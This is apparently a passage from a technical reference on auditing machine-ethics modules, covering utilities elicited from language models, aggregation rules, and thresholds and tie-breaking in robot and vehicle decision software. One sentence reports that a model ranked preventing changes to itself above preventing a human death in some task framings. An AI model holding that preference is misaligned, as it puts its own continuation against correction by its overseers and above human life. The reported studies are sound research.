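It is much cheaper to ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a large scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked in both orders and combined the answers into probabilities. Then they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts that the program will choose x over y with probability

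P = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability between 0 and 1.

Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fit a language model's choices better the larger the model is. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. They also calculated exchange rates. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

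#### Do these numbers contain more than a ranking?

Mazeika and colleagues point out that preferences alone determine only the order of utilities. Information about the size of the gaps comes from the assumption that choices waver more when two outcomes are close in value. Adding a constant to every μ, or multiplying every μ and σ by the same positive number, leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. So the result is an interval scale at best, and its unit is the amount of wavering. If a program always chooses saving five people over saving one, we can infer that the gap is large compared with the noise, but very little about how large.

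Gambles can also put utilities on an interval scale. If a person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's utility lies 70% of the way from C's to A's. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of gambles matched the probability-weighted average of their prizes' utilities. The mismatch was smaller in larger models, which is their best evidence that the numbers are more than ordinal.

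Later work casts doubt on a single scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares the observed choices with what any model of one fixed scale plus random noise could produce. In every combination of language model and dataset, the preferences were significantly less transitive than noise could explain. This is compatible with a low rate of outright circles, because the newer test also uses how often each outcome wins. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with flights, flats and hotel rooms. It tests whether one utility in dollars can account for the average answers to several types of question.

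In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, each written as a series of seven versions from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent chooser should pick a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Across 16 model set-ups, an average of only 59.5% of the series met that standard, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. The standard is strict, since one small dip fails a whole series, and most series did rise overall. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had also written the series. Consistency was highest for outcomes about life and species and lowest for personal freedom and religion. This matters for machine ethics because the numbers were least reliable for the kinds of value that a designer can't measure by counting people.

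#### Where is the zero?

Pairwise choices don't determine where zero lies on a utility scale. The exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues don't need a zero, because they only measure how much of one thing is as good as a given amount of another. Anyone who wants positive and negative utilities has to choose one, and researchers choose differently. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, set "no change" to 0, which has a clear meaning. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) sets the average of each domain to 0. That works for a study of rankings, but some of the paper's domains consist entirely of rescues, so the smallest rescues would tend to be negative. A double-effect module that used those numbers would treat saving a few animals as a harm.

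#### Do the numbers hold still?

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options and placed the questions within logs of programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But correlation doesn't depend on where the zero is or how large the unit is, so these checks could not have detected a problem with either.

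Trhlik and colleagues varied the task instead. Five language models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, and the exchange rate between money and a human life changed by a factor of 1.89. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to the AI itself outranked preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but in none when it was a news article.

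The ratios depend on "no change" being the true zero and become very large for outcomes close to it, so the median and the changes of rank are more trustworthy than the extreme cases. Still, a factor of about 2.5 is large for a number that is supposed to be a property of the model. The effect can be even larger in trolley-type dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tried four prompt wordings on OpenAI models, found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points, and argues that no wording is neutral.

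Language models also make moral questions look more settled than they are. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models 14 kidney cases that people had answered in an earlier study. Of the human answers, 17.3% went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the answers from each model. The models, such as GPT-4o, are no longer recent, but a designer who polled them would have got ranges that were far too narrow.

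Even if a language model's answers were perfectly stable, its preferences would only be facts about the model, and they would give Mr. Smith no reason to accept being lied to. A survey of elderly people in care at least measures the views of those who have to live with the robot. Utilities elicited from a model can help a designer list outcomes and rank them roughly, but I would not use them to set either end of a range.

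### Writing the range down

A designer should fix each range before running the modules. Someone who has already seen the verdict may be tempted to adjust the range until the verdict looks as firm or as fragile as they want.

The designer should also record how the numbers relate to each other. If the death of one person may count anywhere from −1 to −6 and the death of five anywhere from −3 to −10, some combinations make one death worse than five, which nobody defends. It's better to record that each life counts the same, so that the two numbers change together. A range also doesn't specify which of its values are more likely, so a designer who draws values from it at random is adding an assumption about their likelihood.

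Here is how the entries for the trolley and the lie might look. They are this reference's own illustration.

| Input | Defensible range | Basis | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: loss of five lives compared with one | 5 to 1 | head count, each life equal | whether age should matter |
| Trolley: zero point | from death to survival, both included | arguments for each position | which zero double effect requires |
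| Lie: false belief | 0 or below, size unknown | general agreement that deception is no benefit | how bad it is if it helps the person deceived |
| Lie: health | above 0, size from QALYs if a doctor can estimate the gain | official valuation | how to convert it into units of false belief |

The last two rows look unsatisfactory because nobody knows the rate at which a health benefit offsets the lie. Publishing the values as −1 and +5 hid this. A repeated survey of patients, relatives and carers could narrow the range, for instance by asking how large a health benefit would have to be before they would accept the lie.

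### Values with no common unit

Some philosophers would say there is no rate for a survey to measure, because Mr. Smith's health and his not being deceived are different kinds of value and neither can be converted into the other.

A standard argument that people don't always place options on a single scale uses a small improvement. Suppose a carer thinks that lying is neither better nor worse than honesty here. If the two were equally good, a slightly larger health benefit from lying would make the lie better. Many people would still be torn, so the options were not equal and the carer was not using a single scale. The usual reply is that the carer may have a scale but be unsure where the options lie on it, since a small improvement wouldn't resolve that uncertainty either. It is very hard to tell from someone's choices which explanation is right.

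Forced choices make it harder to tell whether someone finds two options incomparable or nearly equal. A person who finds them incomparable may pick differently each time, and a Thurstonian model then assigns them nearly equal utilities. Surveys should therefore let respondents decline to choose. Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip for this purpose, and found that people used such options while language models rarely did.

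Eckersley argues that because some outcomes can't be compared, systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a utility function in the strict sense. Eckersley proposes a partial order instead, in which one outcome can be better than, worse than or equal to another, or the two can be incomparable. Some sets of plausible principles generate a circle of outcomes in which each has to be at least as good as the one before it, even though they can't all be equally good. Eckersley proves that a designer has to leave at least two of the comparisons in such a circle open, because if only one is open, the others still settle it by transitivity.

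The objection is less of a problem for an auditor than it sounds, because Sen's method already covers the case where no common unit exists. The auditor lets the weights take any positive value and keeps only the rankings that hold for all of them. The utilitarian verdict on the boat holds under all positive weights, but the verdict on the lie does not. If health and honesty really are incomparable, "undetermined" is the correct output for the lie.

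People who say that a value can't be given a number sometimes mean that no amount of health could justify the lie. This ranks honesty above health, which implies that the two can be compared. An outright prohibition, such as double effect's ban on harmful means, expresses the view accurately and requires only that the false belief have a negative utility, whatever its size. Changing that utility from −1 to −1,000 would not express the view, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh it.

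## Check the rule that combines the values

Even after a designer has settled every number in a model, with a common unit and an agreed zero, the module needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one assessment of each option, and a different rule can reverse the verdict.

### Four rules for the same numbers

In this example, a robot has three possible plans. Plan A leaves three people with well-being of 9, 9 and 1. Plan B leaves the same three with 6, 6 and 5. Plan C has the same results as plan B but brings a fourth person into existence, with well-being of 3. The calculations here and in the next subsection are original to this report.

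| Rule | Plan A (9, 9, 1) | Plan B (6, 6, 5) | Plan C (6, 6, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Average | 6.33 | 5.67 | 5.00 |
| Worst-off person | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of square roots | 7.00 | 7.14 | 8.87 |

HERA's utilitarian module uses the sum, which favours plan A over plan B. The average must also favour A, because each plan has three people and both sums are therefore divided by three. The worst-off rule favours B because it compares only the lowest scores. It would still favour B if plan A gave the first two people 900 each.

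The sum of square roots is a priority-weighted rule, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. Prioritarians hold that benefits should be weighted this way. Raising a person from 1 to 4 adds one point to the total, the same as raising a person from 9 to 16. Here B has the slightly higher total.

How much extra priority the worse-off get also depends on a hand-assigned number, the power to which each score is raised. A square root is a power of 0.5, but plan A would win with any power between about 0.61 and 1. The result also depends on where zero is set, even when the same people exist in both plans. If every score were 2 points higher, A would win under the square-root rule by 8.37 to 8.30.

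An auditor who wants to try another rule in HERA should first check whether each entry in the model stands for one person. In the trolley case, the lowest entry is −1 for throwing the switch and −5 for refraining, so a rule that compares the lowest entries would favour throwing it. But the −5 represents five people at −1 each. The worst-off person dies either way, so comparing the worst-off person under each option gives a tie. Grouping the five people into one variable doesn't affect a sum, but it changes the result of a worst-off rule.

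### When options differ in how many people exist

Adding the fourth person to plan B raises the total from 17 to 20 and lowers the average from 5.67 to 5. Of the three plans, C now ranks first by total, A by average, and B by the worst-off rule.

As mentioned earlier, the sum in this case depends on the zero point. Lowering every score by 4 gives the fourth person −1, and plan B then has a higher total than plan C, 5 to 4. Plan B has the higher average on either scale. So a designer who uses totals here has to decide at what level a life is worth adding.

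Both versions have consequences that most people dislike, as Eckersley explains. Adding people whose lives are barely worth living always raises the total, so a huge population of them can outrank a small, very happy one. On the scale above, a hundred people at 0.2 have a total of 20, which beats plan A. Under the average rule, adding one person in agony can rank above adding many happy people. If 1,000 people are at 9, adding another 1,000 at 8 lowers the average to 8.5, while adding one person in agony at −10 lowers it only to 8.98.

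Eckersley argues that a fixed exchange rate between a total and an average makes no sense, which is a problem for a designer who tries to compromise by giving points for both. For example, if a point of average counts as much as ten points of total, plan B beats plan C by about 74 to 70. But if each population is copied a million times, the totals become 17 million and 20 million while the averages still contribute only about 57 and 50 points, so C wins.

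The systems that Eckersley has in mind include software that allocates doctors' time and money. Few robots decide who will exist, but these allocations can affect how long people live and how many children they have.

### Where the rule sits in the program

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide a machine's moral decision-making into three stages. In moral evaluation, the program identifies the morally relevant factors and works out how good or bad each option is. In moral assessment, it classifies options as permissible or forbidden. In the moral decision, it picks a permissible option and carries it out. If there are none, it falls back on something else, such as asking a human. HERA's sum belongs to the first stage, its comparison of sums to the second, and the robot's response to conflicting verdicts to the third.

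They also distinguish three kinds of aggregation:

- Value aggregation combines morally relevant values into an assessment of an option. The values may belong to different people, or they may be of different kinds, such as privacy and truth.
- Uncertainty aggregation combines assessments across possible situations or moral views, for instance by weighting each by its probability.
- Choice aggregation, the kind used in voting, combines several people's rankings into a collective choice.

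In their main example, a program that moderates a social media platform has to decide whether to censor a posted news article about chemical weapons that includes the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Three factors matter, and each counts for an option (+), against it (−) or neither (0).

| Factor | Censor | Leave online |
|---|---|---|
| The photo shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | 0 | + |
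| It is a historical document | − | + |

Baum and Slavkovik first count the plus signs, which gives 1 for censoring and 2 for leaving the post online. Their second rule uses only the mark for each option's most decisive factor. If that factor is history for censoring and the child's nudity for leaving the post online, both options get a minus and tie. The result then depends on the test for permissibility. Only leaving the post online is permissible if an option needs two plus signs, but both options may be forbidden if any minus is a veto.

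These rules also contain hidden choices. Counting plus signs ignores objections, so an option with two merits and ten drawbacks would still score 2. The priority rule ties only because a different factor decides each option. The program would censor the post if the child's nudity decided both options, and leave it up if history decided both. The list of relevant factors matters too. Baum and Slavkovik list only the nudity as relevant to censoring, but their table also marks history against censoring. A veto rule applied only to the listed factor would permit censoring, because the nudity doesn't count against it.

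Can anything be said in general about which rules are acceptable? Baum and Slavkovik propose four conditions for value aggregation and regard each as minimal and widely accepted:

1. A single value comes out unchanged.
2. Adding a neutral value makes no difference.
3. Adding a good value makes the result higher.
4. If one value rises and the rest stay the same, the result does not fall.

The plans above can be used as a test (this reference's own). The sum meets all four conditions. The sum of square roots fails the first, because it turns a single 9 into a 3, but a designer can fix that by squaring the total, which doesn't change any ranking. The average and the worst-off rule both fail the third condition, because adding a person at 3 to plan B lowers the average from 5.67 to 5 and the worst-off score from 5 to 3. They also fail the second, because adding a person at 0 would lower both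 results.

So conditions that look uncontroversial exclude two well-known views about distribution. Someone who cares about average well-being or about the worst-off would object that the third condition assumes what is in dispute. That objection seems fair when the values belong to different people. It is less convincing when the values are features of one option, since an extra merit shouldn't make an option worse.

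### Rankings instead of numbers

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by ranking outcomes instead of assigning them numbers. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, designed a reasoner that works this way, with a utilitarian, a deontological and a double-effect module. They describe a situation by facts with two opposite values, such as "humans safe" and "humans harmed". The designer marks the facts that result from each option as positive or negative, and states which facts are preferable to which.

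The utilitarian module compares two options twice, once on their positive facts and once on their negative facts. If one option wins both comparisons, it is permissible and the other is forbidden. If neither wins both, the module returns "undetermined" for both.

Some facts are hard to compare, such as the safety of people and the safety of a factory. Bonnemains and colleagues therefore sort facts into fields, in this case humans and goods, and let the designer rank the fields. Any benefit in the higher field then outweighs every benefit in the lower one, and the same holds for harms.

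They test the reasoner on a dilemma of their own. An enemy missile launcher is set to attack an allied munitions factory, and a drone is on its way to destroy the launcher. Before the drone gets there, a missile heads for a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile with its own body, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can go on to destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

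| Module and rule | Block the missile | Pursue the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, fields not ranked | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, humans ranked above goods | permissible | forbidden |
| Deontological | permissible | permissible |
| Double effect, "each for one" | forbidden | permissible |
| Double effect, "one for each" | forbidden | forbidden |

The utilitarian module cannot produce a verdict without a ranking of fields, so the whole verdict comes from one line in the model that ranks humans above goods. Taken literally, this ranking makes a bruise on one civilian worse than the loss of every factory in the country. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that such a ranking can lead to questionable conclusions because it ignores magnitude.

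The deontological module permits both options because the designers classified both decisions as good. The double-effect module forbids blocking the missile because doing so saves the civilians by means of a negative fact, the destruction of the drone. Bonnemains and colleagues note that their version of the doctrine rules out self-sacrifice, and they ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

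Pursuing the goal is different because the harm to the civilians does not help protect the factory, so the verdict depends on proportionality. In this model, a negative fact is proportional to a positive one if it is less important or about equally important. This definition covers pairs of facts, but pursuing the goal has one negative fact (humans harmed) and three positive ones (drone undamaged, goal reached, factory undamaged). The program needs an aggregation rule to compare the two sets, and Bonnemains and colleagues offer two.

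- Each for one: go through the negative facts one at a time. For each, look for at least one positive fact to which it is proportional. The option passes if every negative fact has such a partner.
- One for each: go through the positive facts one at a time. For each, look for at least one negative fact that is proportional to it. The option passes if every positive fact has such a partner.

The designers assume that the harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Under "each for one", the harm is the only negative fact and can be paired with saving the factory, so pursuing the goal is permissible. Under "one for each", saving the drone must also be paired with a negative fact. Only the disproportionate harm to the civilians is available, so pursuing the goal is forbidden.

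In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, an earlier version of this work, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier call the same two criteria "democratic" and "elitist" and illustrate them with Sam, who wants a sweet. If Sam steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He thinks the guilt is proportionate to getting the sweet but the punishment is not. "Each for one" rejects the theft because the punishment is not proportionate to any benefit. "One for each" accepts it because the guilt is proportionate to the sweet, and it ignores the punishment.

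Neither criterion adds up the harms or the benefits. Under "each for one", a single large benefit can be matched with any number of harms, provided that each harm is proportional to it separately. Under "one for each", by this reference's reading, pursuing the goal fails only because it brings extra benefits. It would pass if the safety of the factory were its only benefit, or if the explosion also scorched a patch of grass, since that trivial harm is proportional to all three benefits. A proportionality test that an option can pass by doing more damage is hard to defend, so "each for one" looks like the better of the two.

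The choice of criterion can reverse a preference. In another case from Bonnemains and colleagues, the agent can save five people by pushing a man off a bridge into the path of a trolley. They assume that not becoming a murderer is preferable to saving the five, which is preferable to saving the man. Doing nothing results in two positive facts, no murder and the man alive. Under "each for one", the five lives are preferable to this pair because they are preferable to the man's life. Under "one for each", by this reference's calculation, the pair is preferable because avoiding murder is preferable to saving the five.

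In the utilitarian module, the designers rank humans above goods without exception, yet in the double-effect module they treat harm to humans as proportionate to saving a factory. If they had applied the utilitarian ranking in both modules, pursuing the goal would have failed both criteria. A military planner could defend the difference by saying that the factory's weapons protect other people, but then the model should include those people.

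Bonnemains and colleagues discuss their own influence on the results at length. People choose and calibrate the sensors, interpret the data and select the relevant facts, and they tend to notice facts that suit their purpose. Whether a fact counts as positive may change in a military setting. Whether a decision is good also depends on context. For example, reporting a criminal is different from reporting someone to the authorities in 1945. The preference for five lives over one might change if the designers knew who the people were. Judgments of proportionality rest on common sense and personal conviction, and the two aggregation criteria are among many possible ones. Bonnemains and colleagues claim that formal definitions make this subjectivity easier to locate, not that they remove it. The drone case supports this claim, since a reader can trace each change of verdict to a specific line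 of the model.

### A planner that mixes several rules

Some designers respond to the choice between rules by using several at once. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present software that chooses the path of a self-driving car. At each step it generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The risk cost of a path is

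J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

where the w's are weights and the four terms have these meanings:

- J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk of all road users. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this principle as utilitarian.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm that any collision could cause, regardless of its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It derives from the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off.
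- J_R, the responsibility term, is a deduction for the risk of road users who create danger themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules.

(The preprint prints the formula's last term as J_B, but its text shows that it should be J_R.) In normal driving, the program adds penalties for discomfort and lost time and picks the path with the lowest total.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to be settled by social consensus. In their tests, they set the weights equal and compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner, while those to the car were about the same. In the accidents that occurred, the total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The simulation left out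 the responsibility term because the other traffic didn't react to the car. The results support considering other people's risks, but they can't show that equal weights are the right ones, because the experiment didn't test any others.

Equal weights do not appear to be neutral under the published formulas. The following calculations are this reference's own and concern those formulas, not the program's code.

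Suppose one path exposes two road users to risks of 1 and 5 in a thousand. The average is 3 and the difference is 4, so the two terms add up to 7. On another path both have a risk of 5, so the average is 5, the difference is 0 and the total is 5. If nothing else differs, the planner chooses the second path because it has the lower total, even though it is worse for one person and better for nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The choice also breaks the fourth of Baum and Slavkovik's conditions, that improving one value should never make the result worse. The problem can arise with any number of road users when w_E is more than half of w_B, so a designer can avoid it by keeping w_E below that level.

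The terms also differ in size. A collision with a probability of 0.001 and a harm of 0.8 has a risk of 0.0008. The maximin term ignores the probability, so with γ at 1 it is 0.8, a thousand times as large. In effect, γ is another weight, because raising it shrinks the maximin term, but γ would have to be about 32 to bring that term down to 0.0008.

Averaging also makes each person's risk count for less against lost time when more road users are present. All the paths in one traffic scene involve the same road users, so the average and the sum rank them alike on risk, but the planner weighs the average against lost time. If a cyclist has a risk of 0.01 and everyone else has none, the Bayes term is 0.005 with two road users and 0.0005 with twenty, so the cyclist's safety counts for a tenth as much on the busier street. Geisslinger and colleagues average on purpose, so that the costs don't depend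 on how many people are present, but a utilitarian who cares about total harm would object.

The responsibility term has a related problem, because its printed definition, unlike the Bayes term's, is not divided by the number of road users. With four road users, the Bayes term counts a quarter of each person's risk. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.5, the responsibility term subtracts half of that person's risk, so the two terms together reward the planner for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say they gave the two terms equal weight to prevent this, so the code presumably includes the missing division, which is worth checking before reusing the formulas.

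In later work on the planner, Geisslinger's *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to set the weights. Someone still has to choose the respondents and the method for combining their answers, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that such choices are moral ones too. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) instead trains a driving program on a composite ethical cost that combines collision probability with the severity of harm. An auditor of such a system has to examine the cost function used in training as well as the finished program.

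Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report a debate over the Geisslinger planner, including the criticism that some of its principles can directly conflict. They themselves object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A truck and a small car face different harm in the same crash, and a driver may not see a car in the blind spot. They compare three costs: an egoistic one for the car's own risk, an altruistic one for everyone else's, and a collective one that averages the two.

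In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% compared with the egoistic cost, and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic cost did worst on overall risk because it put so much risk on the car. As this reference reads the definitions, the collective cost gives the same weight to every road user's risk of colliding with the car, which makes it a rescaled sum and the closest of the three to utilitarianism. Tolksdorf and colleagues measured overall risk by the same collective cost that the planner was minimising, so the collective cost's good score on that measure is less informative than the shift in risk from others to the car.

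### Is the rule part of the theory?

A utilitarian might say that none of this is a problem for utilitarianism, which requires maximising the sum of well-being and so leaves designers no choice of aggregation rule. On this view, a designer who substitutes the worst-off rule has switched to another theory.

If two modules use the same well-being scores but reach different verdicts on plans A and B because one adds the scores and the other protects the worst-off, the difference is one of principle. Calling it an artefact of the inputs would be misleading, because better estimates of the scores wouldn't make the two rules agree in general.

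But the name "utilitarian" leaves several choices open. Eckersley counts maximising total well-being, maximising average well-being and avoiding suffering as different utilitarian objectives, and they conflict. The name also doesn't supply the common unit that a false belief and good health would need. And designers apply it to rules that a philosopher might not recognise. This is how I would label the rules in this section:

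| Rule | Can a designer fairly call it utilitarian? |
|---|---|
| Sum of well-being, with everyone counted equally | yes, this is the standard version |
| Average well-being | yes, as a rival version that can give different rankings when the number of people varies |
| Sum of square roots | only if the inputs are resources such as money; if they are well-being, the rule is prioritarian |
| Worst-off person | no, although it still judges options by their results |
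| Weighted mix of average, equality and maximin | no, although one part of it is |
| Separate comparisons of positive and negative facts | only in part |

The entry for square roots can be read in two ways. If the scores are amounts of money, the square root may be an estimate of how much well-being the money produces, since an extra £1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A utilitarian can add up those estimates. If the scores already measure well-being, the square root gives extra moral weight to the worse-off, which a utilitarian rejects. The code is identical in both cases, so an auditor can only tell which applies by finding out what the scores measure.

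The last entry is the module in the drone case, which Bonnemains and colleagues describe as a combination of positive and negative utilitarianism. Suppose one option has benefits worth 100 and harms worth −2, while its rival has benefits worth 10 and harms worth −1. Standard utilitarianism adds the values and favours the first option by 98 to 9. The module compares benefits and harms separately, and it returns "undetermined" because the first option has greater benefits but also greater harms. Someone who saw only that verdict might conclude that utilitarianism in general has no answer here.

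## Check thresholds and the handling of ties

In HERA's trolley model, throwing the switch totals 4 and refraining totals −4, but the program still needs a rule that sorts these totals into permissible and forbidden. That rule contains a threshold, and it also settles what happens when options tie. The main kinds are:

| Threshold | Rule | What else the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | permissible if no rival has a higher total | the other options |
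| Tolerance | permissible if the total is within a set distance of the highest | the other options and the unit |
| Minimum score | permissible if the total reaches a set level | the unit and the zero point |
| Proportionality test | permissible only if benefits exceed harms by a set amount | the unit and the zero point |
| Threshold deontology | forbidden unless the benefit of breaking a rule reaches a set level | the unit |

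If a minimum score or a proportionality test sets its level at 0, changing the unit no longer affects whether an action passes, but moving the zero point still can. The last two thresholds belong to double-effect and deontological modules, so they bring utility units into theories that are supposed to consider more than totals.

### A tie in the trolley case

Suppose a designer decides that the life on the sidetrack is worth as much as the other five combined, so that the person's death counts as −5 and their survival as +5. Both options then total 0. The following table, calculated for this reference, compares a value of 5 with values just below and above it.

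| Value of the one life | Total: throw / refrain | Utilitarian: throw / refrain | Double effect: throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 / −1 | permissible / forbidden | permissible |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | permissible / permissible | forbidden |
| 6 | −1 / 1 | forbidden / permissible | forbidden |

The modules agree about the switch at 4 and at 6. They disagree only at 5, because Lindner and colleagues use "at least" in the utilitarian test and "greater than" in double effect's proportionality condition. If both rules used "at least", the disagreement would disappear.

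Neither rule is a mistake. A utilitarian module that demanded a strictly higher total would forbid every option tied for the highest total, leaving the robot with no permitted action. If there really are five people on each track, it seems reasonable for a defender of double effect to ask what justifies killing one group to save the other. The disagreement is less interesting if the 5 was a rough guess. In Berreby and colleagues' version of double effect, a total of 0 passes, so two programs' double-effect modules can give different verdicts on the same tie.

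When two actions tie for the highest utility, a robot permitted to do either still has to choose one. Python's built-in `max` function returns the first of several equal items, so the order in which a designer listed the options can decide who dies. An auditor can test for this by reversing the list and checking whether the choice changes.

### Rounding

Ties are more common than they should be in HERA because its definition allows only integers as utilities. If a designer thinks the one life is worth 4.6, throwing the switch totals 0.4 and refraining −0.4. The utilitarian module requires the switch and double effect permits it. Rounding 4.6 to 5 produces the tie above, so the utilitarian module now also permits refraining, and double effect forbids the switch. (This is again this reference's own calculation.)

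Rounding can also remove a harm. If the smart home's designers had scored the lights at −0.4 instead of −1, the value would have rounded to 0, and the ban on harmful means would not have stopped the evacuation.

Multiplying every utility by 10 or 100 before rounding solves this problem. HERA's rules compare totals with each other or with 0, so the multiplication doesn't change any verdict, and −46 and +46 fit the definition just as −5 and +5 do.

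Programs that allow decimals can miss real ties. Computers store most decimals approximately, and in many programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 comes out very slightly higher than 0.3. Under exact maximisation, an option with benefits of 0.1 and 0.2 would then beat an option with one benefit of 0.3.

### Tolerances

A designer can deal with such accidents by treating options as tied when their totals differ by less than a set tolerance. A tolerance of a billionth is harmless. Larger tolerances, meant to stop a robot from forbidding something over a trivial difference, have two faults.

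Suppose three options have total utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the tolerance is 1. The highest total is 1.6, so the option at 0.8 is within the tolerance and therefore permissible, while the option at 0 is forbidden. If the best option becomes unavailable, the highest total is 0.8, and the option at 0 becomes permissible.

Under exact maximisation, removing the best option also changes verdicts, since the next best becomes permissible, but an option never becomes permissible while a better one remains. With a tolerance, the module treats 0 and 0.8 as equally acceptable when they are the only options, but as different when a third option is present. A designer who forgets to list the best option will therefore get a more lenient verdict on the worst.

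The second fault is that the effect of the tolerance depends on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying all three utilities by 10 gives 0, 8 and 16, which express the same preferences. But if the tolerance is still 1, the middle option is no longer permissible and only the top one is. The designer also has to multiply the tolerance by 10, which is easy to forget if one person sets the utilities and another writes the rule. It helps to state the tolerance in terms of something real, such as a tenth of the value of a life.

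Setting the tolerance as a share of the gap between the best and worst options solves the unit problem, but it makes the verdicts depend on how bad the worst option is. With a share of one half, the options at 0.8 and 1.6 are permissible and the option at 0 isn't. If the designer adds a terrible option at −10, the gap grows to 11.6 and the tolerance to 5.8, so the option at 0 becomes permissible too.

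Rounding can also change which options tie under a tolerance. If options tie when their utilities differ by less than 1, then 0.8 and 1.6 tie, but their rounded values, 1 and 2, do not.

Duties can need a tolerance as well. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that delivers packages and has a duty to rescue, as quickly as possible, people who fall into the water. The agent always puts this duty ahead of the delivery, so it can't take a slightly longer route that would deliver the package on the way, even if the people are in no danger and merely unable to climb out. If the duty were to arrive within a minute of the fastest possible time, the conflict between rescue and delivery would often disappear.

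### Minimum scores and proportionality

A minimum score avoids the first fault of tolerances, because adding or removing other options can't affect whether an option reaches the minimum. The drawback is that any number of options may pass, including all or none. With a minimum of 0, throwing the switch passes in the published trolley model and refraining fails. With the zero point moved to survival, both totals are negative and both options fail. In the case of the doctor with three treatments, the same minimum permits two treatments if the good is helpfulness and all three if it is respect for the right to life. (These verdicts are this reference's own.)

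Proportionality tests in double effect are often minimum scores too. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) requires an action's net utility to exceed a positive number γ. In its trolley simulation, two people are on the main track and one is on the sidetrack, each death counts −1, everything else counts 0, and γ is 0.5. The program permits switching the trolley to the sidetrack but forbids pushing a man in front of it, because his death would be a means of saving the two.

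If the program counts each death once and treats a prevented death as a gain, net utility is always a whole number of lives, so any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives the same verdicts as 0.5. On this count, the switch has a net utility of 1, so it fails when γ is exactly 1.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the doctrine informally as requiring that benefits outweigh harms "by a significant amount". A fixed γ of 0.5 doesn't capture that, since it would let an agent kill 1,000 people as a side effect of saving 1,001. Requiring benefits to be at least 1.5 times the harms would come closer. An agent could then kill one person as a side effect of saving two, but not 1,000 in saving 1,001, whatever unit the utilities were measured in.

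Their printed formula also adds up utilities at every moment until a time horizon, so how demanding γ is depends on the horizon. By this reference's calculation, a lasting net benefit of 0.1 per moment fails the proportionality test after five moments, when it totals exactly 0.5, and passes after six. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger. That is right for the conditions on intentions and means, because there are more moments at which a violation could occur, but a longer horizon makes it easier for a lasting benefit to pass the proportionality test.

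### When a constraint gives way

A strict deontological module ignores utility levels when it rules out a plan. *Bounded Morality* (2026) scores a plan that obeys all the rules by the sum of its utilities, with later ones discounted, and scores a plan that breaks a rule at minus infinity, which no finite benefit can offset. But if every available plan breaks a rule, they all tie at minus infinity. A program that permits any plan that scores at least as high as the others would then permit all of them, even if one kills a single person and another kills a thousand.

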